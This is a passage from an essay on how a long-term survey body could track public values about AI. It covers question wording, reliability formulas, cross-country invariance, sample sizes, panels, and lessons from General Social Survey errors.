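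The American result also does not hold in most other places. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed.

### Earning a place in the core

Every core question takes up interview time for decades, so the body should be cautious about adding one. For general values, it can copy questions from older surveys, as James Davis did for the General Social Survey. Questions about AI have no comparable history, so the body can test them in modules before adding them to the core.

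A sensible rule would be to run a question in three waves of a module before deciding whether to move it to the core. It should move if respondents still understand it in the third wave, the same people answer it consistently, few say they are unsure, it works in every language, and developers or regulators will probably face the same choice again in twenty years. Questions whose answers change a lot between waves shouldn't be preferred to those whose answers stay stable, since large changes may reflect a week's news. If the staff keep the wording fixed during the trial, the module waves become the first points of the core series, so the trial doesn't delay the start of the series.

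Most judgements of particular behaviour would never leave the modules, which is fine, because developers need them for immediate decisions.

### Wording that outlasts the products

Researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told respondents that AI lets machines do "things that usually need human intelligence". The definition names no product, which helps, but it may still become outdated. Once machines do most translation, for example, translation will no longer usually need human intelligence. The examples that followed, such as self-driving cars, will probably become outdated sooner. It would be safer to list what the system does for people, such as giving advice or carrying out tasks, and to read out the same list in every wave.

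Our World in Data (2026) counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that show trends over time. In one, YouGov asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Respondents could take "robot" to mean a humanoid machine or any clever software, and the share who read it each way has probably changed already. Annenberg's question about the next decade doesn't mention products, but it calls for a forecast, and people can become gloomier about what will happen without any change in what they value.

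Questions about people's roles will stay relevant longer than questions about particular software. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) asked participants to imagine an AI assistant passing on personal information and to judge particular messages as the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. Those three roles will exist whatever the assistant looks like. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people whether a technology should be developed and then what would change their minds. Adding that second question is an easy way to find out how well a module question will hold up over time. If most objectors say they would accept the system once it stopped making mistakes, their answers are about current performance and will change when it improves.

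Plain vocabulary also helps. Pew's Eileen Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" when it surveys the general public.

### Reliability

A question is reliable if people whose views haven't changed give the same answer when asked again. Two interviews can't establish this, because a person who answers differently may have changed their mind or may have answered carelessly. With three interviews, researchers can separate the two. If the correlations between answers in interviews 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 are $r_{12}$, $r_{23}$ and $r_{13}$, the reliability is

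$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Careless answering lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change accumulates and so lowers $r_{13}$, the correlation between the first and third interviews, the most. If answers in neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.60 and those in the first and third at 0.45, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.45, or 0.80. Real change accounts for the remaining drop from 0.80 to 0.60 between neighbouring interviews. The formula assumes that errors in different interviews are unrelated and that the question is equally reliable each time.

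*Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) applied three-interview methods to the survey's panels. Of 293 core items, 62 had a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Items about facts of a person's background or religion were more reliable than items about opinions. Fifteen items fell below 0.40, most of them about discrimination and racial stereotypes. Even the core of a highly respected survey contains questions that people answer rather inconsistently, and this seems to happen most on contested moral subjects.

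Unreliable questions make changes in opinion look smaller than they are. Suppose one respondent in ten on each side of a yes-or-no question picks the wrong answer by accident. A true rise in "yes" answers from 40% to 50% would then appear as a rise from 42% to 50%, so the survey would understate the change by a fifth.

Published scales of attitudes to AI often report internal consistency, which measures how similarly people answer related questions on one occasion. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025), for example, reports a coefficient of 0.92 for a Japanese scale, based on one survey of 3,689 people. A body that tracks change also needs to know whether people would answer the same way next year, which this coefficient doesn't show.

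### Answers without a settled opinion

Some people answer survey questions on subjects they have never thought about. Yam said that when Pew offers "not sure" on AI questions, the share choosing it sometimes reaches the high teens or low twenties in percent. Fewer people seem to have an opinion on specific questions. In Jungherr and colleagues' American sample, 928 of 1,000 people gave an opinion on the principle about life-and-death decisions, but only 779 rated the automatic defence system.

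How researchers treat people who haven't heard of AI, or don't know what they think of it, can matter more than any trend. In the World Values Survey data, 4,730 respondents had not heard of AI and 1,963 said they didn't know whether it was good or bad. Flanders and Nungsari found that changing how they classified the "don't know" answers moved the estimated share of people able to evaluate AI by as much as 32.4 percentage points in one country. The body should offer "not sure" in the same way every time and publish the share who choose it, since a fall in that share over the years would itself be a finding.

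A middle answer is harder to interpret, because it can mean indifference or strong feelings in both directions. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that a model that placed all the answers on one line from negative to positive fitted badly, scoring 0.63 on an index where 1 is perfect. A model with separate dimensions for positive and negative views scored 0.85, and 0.93 after adjustments. People can expect great benefits and great harm at once, so the body should ask about each separately.

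### The same meaning in every language

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers, apart from random error, whatever group or country they belong to. Researchers test it with several questions on one subject. For person $i$ in country $g$, they model the answer to question $j$ as

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

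where $\eta_i$ is the person's underlying view, $\lambda_{jg}$ is how strongly the answer responds to it, $\tau_{jg}$ is the starting level and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is random error. If the word for "concerned" is milder in one language, people there will agree more readily, $\tau$ will be higher, and the country will look more worried than it is.

The tests go from least to most strict. Configural invariance requires only that the same questions belong together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal $\lambda$, and lets researchers compare how views relate to other things, such as education. Scalar invariance requires equal $\tau$ as well, and researchers need it to compare averages safely. At each step, they check how much worse the model fits. *Validity and Reliability Analysis of the Artificial Intelligence–Digital Life Balance Scale* compares men and women, and its fit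 index fell from 0.909 to 0.904 to 0.900 across the three tests. A common rule allows a drop of 0.01 per step, so this scale passes.

Attitude measures are harder to compare across countries than between sexes. The model of support for military AI that Jungherr and colleagues used passed the metric test across nine countries, but its one-factor version failed the scalar test. Older surveys have the same problem. According to *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), a World Values Survey measure of support for liberal democracy failed the scalar test across sixty countries, and only a looser method made the results roughly comparable. Many AI scales have not yet been tested across countries. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested a Chinese version of one scale across sexes and academic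 disciplines, among 920 undergraduates.

Some survey questions are comparable across countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* reports that questions about water shortages met or came close to the scalar standard in Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Uganda and the United States. They are about people's own experience, which probably translates better than "trust" or "concern", and this is another reason for survey questions to describe situations.

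A single question can't be put through these tests, so the body needs to ask several on each main subject, at least in some waves. If a translation makes people sound half a point more worried in every wave, the error distorts rankings of countries but cancels out when the body measures change within that country.

### A sample core

The ten questions below are examples, and each would need testing in every language. Before the third question, interviewers would explain that AI means computer systems that give advice, make decisions or carry out tasks for people. Every question would allow "not sure" as an answer.

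1. *Is the world better off or worse off because of science and technology?* This was the best predictor of views on AI in the World Values Survey, whose exact wording the body should copy.
2. *Do people have a right to the truth about their own situation, even when it will distress them?* The answers give a baseline for question 7.
3. *How much good do you expect AI to do in this country?* Respondents would choose from "none" to "a great deal", which leaves room for people who also expect harm.
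4. *How much harm do you expect AI to do in this country?* With a separate answer on harm, analysts could tell growing fear from fading hope.
5. *If an adult wants to do something legal that could harm only themselves, should others try to stop them?* Disputes about guardrails are partly disputes about this, and it makes sense without any reference to AI.
6. *Who should have the most say over how AI systems behave: the companies that make them, governments, the people who use them, or the public as a whole?* The answers would show whether people still want the public to have the authority that its supporters claim for it.
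7. *Should an AI tell a woman with cancer about her poor chances if she has not asked, find out first whether she wants to know, or answer only what she asked?* The situation is old enough to last, and half the sample could answer it about a doctor.
8. *When most experts agree but some do not, should an AI give the majority's view, or set out both views and leave people to decide?* This separates two of the demands that PRISM participants made in the name of truth.
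9. *Should an AI talk like a friend, talk like a machine, or let each user choose?* PRISM participants who raised the subject were divided, and the third option shows how many would be content with a setting.
10. *Are there decisions that an AI should never make without a person's approval, even if it makes them better than people do?* The last clause takes current performance out of the question, so improvements in AI should not make it obsolete. Because people may accept in a particular case what they reject in principle, a module in each wave should add a few cases.

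## Sizing the sample and the span of years

With 2,000 interviews in each wave, a value-monitoring body would need about 15 years to show that a typical attitude had moved. Founders and sponsors should know this at the start, because the first few reports will contain hardly any trends the staff can defend. A larger sample shortens the wait, but by less than one might hope.

### The smallest detectable change

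Two waves of a survey give slightly different results even when nobody has changed their mind, because interviewers reach different people each time. If a share $p$ of the public gives some answer and $n$ people take part in each wave, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 2 accounts for sampling error in both waves. The design effect, $d$, is the factor by which clustering and weighting raise the variance above that of a simple random sample. Stanford University's *General Social Surveys (GSS)* puts it between 1.5 and 1.8 for the GSS. NORC's *Sampling Design & Weighting* reports that staff judged the early samples of 1,500 to be about as efficient as a simple random sample of 1,000, which implies a $d$ of 1.5.

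Analysts usually call a change significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, since chance alone produces a difference that large only one time in twenty. But a true change of 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, as Skeptric's *Statistical Testing* explains. A survey can therefore reliably detect only changes of about 2.8 standard errors or more.

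With 2,000 people per wave, a design effect of 1.5 and an evenly split question, the standard error of the change between two waves is 1.9 percentage points, and the smallest detectable change is 5.4 points. If only 10% of people hold a view, a change of 3.3 points is detectable. For a group that makes up a fifth of the sample, the change would have to be 12 points on an evenly split question.

The European Social Survey requires each country to aim for an effective sample (the number of interviews divided by the design effect) of at least 1,500, or 800 if its population is under two million. At a design effect of 1.5, a country needs 2,250 interviews to reach 1,500, which is enough to detect a change as small as 5.1 points. A small country that just meets its target of 800 can detect a change as small as 7 points.

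### How fast attitudes move

*An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) lists rates of change for 504 attitudes in the GSS up to 2018, each measured at least three times over at least ten years. The average is 0.34 percentage points a year. At that rate, an attitude takes about 16 years to move 5.4 points. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each subject.

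| Subject | Attitudes | Average change per year (points) | Years needed between two waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay rights | 6 | 1.07 | 5 |
| Race | 41 | 0.51 | 11 |
| Religion | 29 | 0.36 | 15 |
| Government | 77 | 0.32 | 17 |
| Abortion | 10 | 0.28 | 19 |
| Other | 341 | 0.31 | 17 |
| All | 504 | 0.34 | 16 |

Support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast, from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022. Rosenfeld found a rise of 1.67 points a year after excluding the waves in which a word was missing from the question. Two waves just over three years apart would reveal a change that fast.

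The average of 0.34 somewhat overstates how much attitudes move, because it ignores the direction of each change. Sampling error makes two waves differ even when an attitude hasn't moved, and that difference adds to the average. In the example above, an unchanged attitude would appear to have moved by about 1.5 points. The wait for a typical attitude is therefore probably longer than 16 years.

Attitudes to AI may move faster, at least in bursts. The 14-point jump in Americans' concern after ChatGPT appeared was more than seven times the standard error in the example, large enough to see without a statistical test, but concern has barely moved since. No series on AI is old enough to show how fast attitudes usually change, so the body should plan for slow change, which is harder to detect.

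Impatient readers will still want to compare each wave with the last. An attitude drifting at the average pace moves 0.68 points in two years, and a comparison of two waves would show a significant change only about 6% of the time. Each of those significant results would overstate the change at least fivefold, because only differences of at least 3.8 points are significant, and about one in six would be in the wrong direction. Skeptric gives this as a general warning about studies that are too small. Also, if the staff test 60 questions after each wave, about three will show a significant change even if public opinion has not changed.

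### More interviews or more years

Analysts can do better by fitting a straight line through all the waves instead of comparing the first with the last. If the waves take place in years $t_i$, with an average of $\bar{t}$, the standard error of the yearly change is

$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sqrt{d\,p(1-p)/n}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

With eight waves over 14 years, this comes to 0.106 points a year. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable change of 0.30 points a year, just under the GSS average. After 12 years the figure is still 0.36. So the line shortens the wait from about 16 years to about 14, a disappointing gain for six extra waves. The middle waves add little to the estimate of the slope, but they show when a change happened and whether it reversed.

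The calculation also assumes that opinion drifts steadily. In reality, events such as a bad year for the economy or a scandal at an AI company cause temporary swings. These scatter the points around the trend line more than sampling error does, which further lengthens the time needed to detect a trend.

Doubling every sample to 4,000 would cut the time needed to detect average drift from 14 years to 10. Detecting it between two consecutive biennial waves would require about 127,000 interviews in each. Doubling the length of the series improves sensitivity more than doubling the sample. Extending the series from 14 years to 28 lowers the slowest detectable drift from 0.30 points a year to 0.11, while doubling the sample over 14 years lowers it only to 0.21.

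If the body interviewed 1,000 people every year instead of 2,000 every second year, it would still need about 14 years to detect average drift. It could date a jump more precisely, but it could detect a jump between neighbouring waves only if the jump reached 7.7 points. A reasonable compromise is to run the full survey every two years and ask a smaller sample a few questions about AI in the years between.

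### Generations and changes of mind

A country's average view can move because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones (cohort replacement). For a rough estimate of the effect of replacement alone, suppose people live for about 60 years after reaching adulthood, so that roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and a new adult takes their place. If the new adults are 20 points more favourable to something than the people who die, replacement moves the average by a third of a point a year, almost exactly the typical pace of change in the GSS.

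By the same arithmetic, leaving migration aside, turnover can move opinion by at most about 1.7 points a year, and only if every newcomer approves and everyone who dies disapproved. Support for same-sex marriage rose at nearly that rate, so many adults must have changed their minds.

To see how common this is, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which NORC interviewed each person three times over four years. They compared two accounts of how person $i$ arrives at an answer $y$ in wave $t$:

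$$\text{settled dispositions:}\quad y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

$$\text{active updating:}\quad y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

In the first, everyone has a lasting tendency $U_i$, and passing influences and errors $v_{it}$ push the answer away from it only for the moment. In the second, whatever pushes the answer becomes part of the starting point for the next one. The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If views are settled, the first answer predicts the third as well as the second answer does. If people update, the second answer is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

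$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\,y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta\,y_{i1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and $\varphi$ is the relative weight on the second answer. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 points to settled views, and values closer to 1 point to updating.

They ran this on 183 questions and scales about attitudes and behaviour. For 75 of them, about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting change, and most of the estimates of $\varphi$ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. Their example is a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 would still have given the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the only evidence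 of lasting change. This excess was below 1% of the sample for most questions and never above 5%.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) is a second analysis of the same panels. It tested each question separately in each panel, giving 536 cases. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of cases and a model of updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The results pointed to updating in every panel for only three questions, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

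Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, covered a longer period, using the ordinary GSS samples from 1972 to 2018. He measured how much 283 outcomes, including behaviour and identities as well as attitudes, differed between generations and how much they changed within them. The differences between generations were larger for 195 outcomes, or 69%. Some of these differences reflect age. Being retired, for example, is first on his list of the biggest changes, and people born in 1930 are more likely to be retired than people born in 1990 because they are older. However, he found clear signs of such age patterns in only 25 of the outcomes.

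Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent growth in support for legalising marijuana mainly to cohort replacement, but Hout disagrees. He shows that support rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, about 1.6 points a year, which cohort replacement could hardly have produced alone, and he ranks it among the largest changes within generations. The two studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another reason is that, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, if everyone moves in the same direction together, the constant $\alpha$ absorbs the movement and $\varphi$ does not reflect it. Random errors in people's answers also pull $\varphi$ towards 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey's result is good evidence that individuals seldom change position relative to one another over four years, but weaker evidence that the population as a whole does not move.

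How much opinion shifts because people change their minds, and how much because younger cohorts replace older ones, also depends on the subject. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) studied 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries and found that cohort replacement plays a larger part on sensitive issues. Few people find AI awkward to discuss, so the public may revise its views of AI more readily than its views of sex or religion.

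### If AI changes people's views

People's answers about AI can change lastingly without any change in their values. In the GSS panels, the question with the most updating was about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Kiley and Vaisey found a $\varphi$ of 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews, so that people were then being asked about a different president, and only 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely under President Obama. "AI" will also refer to different systems in every wave, so the body should expect changes in the products to shift answers to its attitude questions a good deal.

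AI could also influence people's values, since many now ask it for advice on personal and political matters. If it persuaded adults of all ages, opinion would shift within every generation at once, perhaps faster than it could through younger generations replacing older ones. If it mostly influenced people still forming their views, young people's views would diverge from everyone else's, and the national average would take decades to follow.

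The second possibility matters because young people seem more open to lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent age difference on 22 questions, and younger respondents updated more on 14 of them. On a few, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. If a monitoring body waits for a change among the young to show up in the average, it will notice the change very late. The body should therefore interview extra people under 30 and, like the European Social Survey, start at age 15.

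Surveying a new sample each time can show that values are changing, but it gives poor evidence that AI changed them, because people who use AI heavily differed from other people to begin with. It helps to interview the same people before and after they start using AI, and to compare them with people who don't start. This method fails once nearly everyone uses a few similar models that all influence them in the same direction, because no comparison group is left. The remaining evidence would be a change in trend in a survey series that began before 2022, which is a strong reason to copy questions about general values from the older surveys. A developer that adjusted its models to those series would also have to consider how much of the opinion it was following had come from its own models.

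### Dropout and practice in panels

A panel measures change more precisely than fresh samples of the same size because each person serves as their own comparison. If answers in two waves have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the change becomes

$$SE_{\text{panel}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,p(1-p)(1-r)}{n}}$$

Hout reports that in the GSS panels, people's positions on a liberal-to-conservative scale correlated at 0.62 with their positions two years earlier, and their party identification correlated at 0.81. A panel of 2,000 could detect a change as small as 3.3 points with the first correlation and 2.4 points with the second, compared with 5.4 points for fresh samples of the same size.

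But panels lose members over time. Of the 2,000 people NORC selected in 2006, it reinterviewed 1,536 in 2008 and 1,276 in 2010. Morgan and Lee (2020) report in *Six Alternative Weights that Adjust for Attrition* that each of the three GSS panels lost slightly more than a third of its members within four years. At that rate, only about a sixth of a panel would remain after 16 years, which is roughly the time needed to detect typical drift. A panel that recruits nobody new also grows older and includes no one who has recently reached adulthood, so it misses the generational turnover that drives much of the change in values.

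The people who drop out differ from those who stay. Non-citizens were 32 percentage points more likely to drop out than citizens by birth, and people without a high-school diploma were 16 points more likely to drop out than those whose education ended with one. Respondents whom interviewers had rated as hostile were far more likely to leave than those rated as friendly. Still, Morgan and Lee found that dropout was less closely tied to respondents' characteristics than one might fear.

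Smith and Son (2010), in *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*, checked how much the first round of dropout distorted the results. Of 132 variables, 28 differed significantly between those who stayed and those who left, and the average bias in these 28 was only 1.6 points. That is small for most purposes, but for a body that tracks values it equals nearly five years of typical drift. Weighting can remove only the part of the bias that known characteristics explain.

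Panels also show how much apparent change is error. Smith and Son compared people's answers about facts that could not have changed between the two interviews, and only 67% gave the same answer about the kind of place they had lived in at 16.

Being interviewed can change people's later answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. People may think about a subject afterward, look something up or become more willing to be frank. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of this in at least some GSS questions. The cleanest test compares people on their second GSS interview in 2008 with people on their first. It includes only those who completed at least two interviews, so dropout can't explain the difference. Most questions showed no clear effect. But 54% of the experienced group said that the government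 was spending about the right amount on help for Black Americans, against 44% of the newcomers. In a panel without newcomers, that 10-point gap could have been mistaken for a real change in opinion.

More reassuringly, Pew Research Center found that belonging to its own panel had minimal effects on members' attitudes, although they became slightly more likely to register to vote soon after joining. The risk may be greater for questions about AI, because an interview could prompt someone to try a chatbot. The only sure way to find out is to compare panel members with new people interviewed at the same time. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* followed Austrian voters for up to 23 waves but had no independent fresh samples, so the researchers could only check indirectly, by comparing members who had completed many waves with those who had completed few.

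### A combined design

The body should use fresh samples to measure trends and add a small rotating panel to find out who changes. The GSS did this on a larger scale. In each wave, according to Smith and Son, it interviewed a new sample of about 2,000 people, reinterviewed the previous sample for the first time, and reinterviewed the sample before that for the last time. This came to about 4,900 interviews in 2010.

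A cheaper version would have 3,000 interviews every two years, 2,000 of them with new people. The staff would pick 700 of the new people at random and try to interview them again two and four years later. At the GSS's dropout rates, about 540 would take part the first time and 450 the second, so each wave would include roughly 1,000 reinterviews once the design was fully running. Three interviews per person are enough to separate error from lasting change, and nobody stays long enough to become a professional respondent.

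The panel reduces precision moderately. If reinterviews cost about as much as first interviews, the body could instead interview 3,000 new people per wave for the same money. It could then detect a change of 4.4 points between two waves instead of 5.4, and a line fitted through its waves would show average drift after about 12 years instead of 14. The panel therefore delays the first firm result on a typical attitude by one wave.

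That seems worth accepting to learn whether people's values change after they start using AI, but the panel will be slow to produce useful results. With 450 people completing all three interviews in each group, the body would take almost 20 years to collect as many complete records as Kiley and Vaisey had. Early on, the panel could detect only fairly large differences between people who took up AI and people who did not.

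The staff should calculate the published trends from new respondents only and use the returning ones to study individuals. In every wave, they should also compare the two groups' answers and publish any gap, to show which questions are vulnerable to practice effects. If money runs short, they should cut the panel first. Morgan and Lee recount that after cuts to the American federal budget in 2013, the GSS kept its new sample for 2014 at full size and cancelled the reinterviews of people who had joined in 2012.

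## Keeping results comparable when questions and methods change

Public attitudes typically shift by about a third of a percentage point a year, but changing one word in a question or switching from interviewers to web forms can shift the published figure by several points at once. A monitoring body that lasts for decades will have to make such changes, and it will make others by mistake. Its staff can't tell readers how much public opinion has shifted unless they know how much each of these changes affected the answers.

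### Two rules that conflict

Tom Smith's first rule for studying societal change is not to change the measure. His second, in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005), is to change it when "constant measures produce non-constant measurement". This can happen when a word in the question changes meaning. In 1954 Gallup asked Americans which city had the gayest night life, meaning the most lively. If a pollster repeated the question today, respondents would take it to be about gay bars and clubs.

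The facts a question assumes can also go out of date. The GSS used to ask about spending to "halt the rising crime rate", and then crime stopped rising in most years. In 1937 Gallup asked whether people preferred to get national news from a newspaper or the radio. By the 1950s the question would have needed to include television, and later the internet. Smith remarks that examples like this involve technology because a new technology often replaces an old one very quickly. Questions about AI will probably need rewording more often than questions about religion or marriage.

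The rules conflict because a change that restores a question's meaning also breaks its time series. Smith thinks keeping the wording is enough in the vast majority of cases. He considers some reasons for change clear, such as when a statement is no longer true or nearly everybody now answers a question the same way. Shifts in language are harder to judge. American pollsters rapidly replaced "Negroes" with "Blacks" in the late 1960s, but the later move to "African Americans" was less sweeping. A survey that switched to the newer term at once could have adopted it before its respondents did.

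Suppose one core question is whether people would let an AI assistant spend their money without checking with them first. In twenty years, most household shopping might work that way. The staff should still keep the question, because they want to record any growth in acceptance. But if "assistant" had come to mean a house-cleaning robot, they would have to replace the word, because respondents would be picturing something else. Both changes could easily happen together, so the staff should regularly ask a few respondents what they think the word means.

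Sometimes survey staff have to change questions without time to deliberate. Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, in the middle of GSS fieldwork. *Adjusting the ANES Module in the 2024 General Social Survey Mid-Fielding* (Schapiro, Sparkman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staff adjusted the election questions while interviewing continued.

### The word missing from the marriage question

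In 1988 GSS interviewers began asking Americans whether they agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". From 2006 to 2018 they left out the word "should", apparently by accident, while the survey's documentation still showed the original wording. Jeremy Freese, one of the principal investigators, discovered the omission in 2020, according to Rosenfeld, a sociologist who had relied on the series in his publications.

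Without "should", the sentence describes the law. After the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, same-sex couples had the right to marry, so an opponent of same-sex marriage could truthfully agree with the sentence. Before the decision, a supporter in a state that banned such marriages could truthfully disagree. Agreement with the misworded sentence rose by 2.68 points a year, faster than any attitude Rosenfeld had previously measured, probably in part because people noticed that the law had changed.

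NORC restored the missing word in 2021, and approval appeared to fall from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4%. The drop could reflect a backlash, the wording change, or the move from interviews to web questionnaires in the same wave. It could also be chance, since sampling error alone can produce a difference of that size between two waves of 2,000 people. NORC never used both wordings in the same wave, so researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

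The error also distorted the long-term trend. Rosenfeld had calculated a rise of 1.88 points a year up to 2018 from a series that mixed the two wordings. With only the original wording, and with data up to 2022, the figure is 1.67. That is still unusually fast, but the difference of 0.21 points a year is more than half the rate at which a typical attitude changes, so the same mistake could have accounted for much of the apparent trend in an ordinary series. The correction also left only four usable waves (1988, 2004, 2021 and 2022), with a gap of 17 years in the period of greatest interest.

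### Catching errors before and after fieldwork

The mistake lasted so long because the documentation recorded the question that NORC meant to ask. A new body could guard against this with version control, a programming practice in which software stores every version of a file and marks each difference. Before fieldwork starts, the staff would save the questionnaire exactly as respondents see or hear it, in every language, and compare it with the previous wave's. Someone would have to approve each difference and write down the reason. This check takes little work and would have flagged the missing "should" in 2006 if the staff had compared the live questionnaires and not the planning documents.

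Keeping results comparable means checking page layout and coding as well as wording. Smith recalls that one country lost the last item of a scale when someone copied the list from A4 paper onto a shorter American page. In Detroit, answers to an open question seemed to change greatly between 1955 and 1971, but the differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers. An institution can repeat this check only if it keeps the original answers as well as the codes.

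Users also need a public record of changes. NORC's *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* lists both deliberate and accidental changes to the GSS. Many are tiny, such as "get" in place of "obtain" in a question about gun laws, but others matter a good deal. In 1983 the staff asked about feeling close to "a powerful, spiritual force" without the four questions that normally accompanied it, and the result differed notably from the earlier one. When they restored the full set a year later, the answers returned to about their previous level. Changes in sampling can also cause jumps. A new sampling frame in the 1980s added an area in Utah, and the number of Mormons in the survey rose significantly.

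In its *Log of Suspected Issues under Investigation in the GSS* (2025), NORC also invites users to report problems and promises corrected data about twice a year. NORC's *What's New in 2024* explains that when a variable's categories change, the old version stays available under a name that includes its dates. The two marriage questions are now separate variables, so an analyst is less likely to merge them without noticing.

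But people can repeat an old mistake even when it has been logged. Between 1978 and 1985, GSS procedures accidentally linked which version of the questionnaire people received to their age rank within their household. Staff reported this in 1986. The abstracts in NORC's *Methodological Reports* describe the same kind of error in five waves between 2002 and 2018. The effects were fairly small and NORC has issued corrected weights, but checking new procedures against the old reports might have prevented the second error.

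### Testing a new wording against the old one

When a question does have to change, the best safeguard is a split-sample test, in which staff give the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half in the same wave. Both halves live through the same events and answer by the same survey method, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. The GSS has carried alternative wordings of its questions on government spending since 1984, partly because of the problem with the crime rate. These experiments showed that Americans are consistently more negative about "welfare" than about helping the poor.

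Changes that look harmless should also be tested. The GSS has long asked whether a "Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States" should be free to speak, and its board wanted a term that did not specify a man. One candidate was "Islamic cleric", but Stephen Morgan, a sociologist and later a principal investigator, worried that respondents might associate it with terrorism and answer out of fear. In early 2019, before anyone altered the survey, he compared the old wording with "Islamic cleric" and "Islamic religious leader" in a separate web panel.

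One wave is rarely enough to compare two wordings precisely. With 2,000 respondents divided equally between the wordings and a design effect of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points on an evenly split question. The smallest difference the staff could reliably detect is about 7.7 points, equivalent to more than twenty years of average drift. Running both wordings for three waves and combining the results would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and the smallest detectable difference to 4.4. During those waves, each wording has only half the sample, so short-term trends become less precise.

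Sometimes a debate changes so much that rewording one question is not enough. The old GSS questions on abortion ask whether it should be legal in various circumstances. Sarah Cowan and two colleagues developed additional questions on morality, access, state policy and how people treat one another over the issue. In their procedure, subject experts first describe the terms of the debate now and how they expect them to change. Survey specialists then write and pilot a large set of questions, and only the best go into the main survey. A body monitoring values on AI could do this about every ten years. It should ask the old and new questions together at first, because researchers can't go back and collect the overlapping data later.

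### The decline of face-to-face interviewing

Interviewers' pay and travel make face-to-face surveys expensive, and in many countries fewer people now agree to take part. Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*, report that NORC also had trouble recruiting interviewers in some places in 2022. They estimate that a completed questionnaire cost about 50% more when NORC sent interviewers first than when it offered the web version first.

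The pandemic forced the GSS to replace its in-person interviews without preparation. According to NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021), staff mailed invitations to a sample of 27,591 addresses between December 2020 and May 2021, asking people to answer on the web or, if they preferred, by telephone. They received 4,032 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 17.4%, compared with well over 50% in the past.

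Much else changed at the same time. Because no interviewer was there to select an adult at random, the letters asked for the adult with the most recent birthday, and some households may have let whoever was willing respond. Staff reworded questions for the screen and removed the "don't know" option from opinion questions, though interviewers had always been able to record that answer. Black respondents fell from 16.4% of the unweighted sample in 2018 to 12.3%.

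NORC ran no face-to-face sample alongside the new one, so nobody can say how much of any change between 2018 and 2021 came from the method. This includes the steep fall in the share of "very happy" Americans. NORC still advises researchers who use the 2021, 2022 or 2024 data to include a warning about this.

In 2022 NORC brought interviewers back and ran a randomised experiment. It offered one group of households an interview first and a web survey later, and offered another group the web survey first. Interviewers then visited a random sample of about a fifth of the web-first households that had not responded. Both groups reached a weighted response rate of about 50%. Before the follow-up, 30% of the answers that Wells and colleagues compared differed significantly between the groups, some by more than ten points. After the follow-up, fewer than 4% differed significantly, no more than chance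 would produce.

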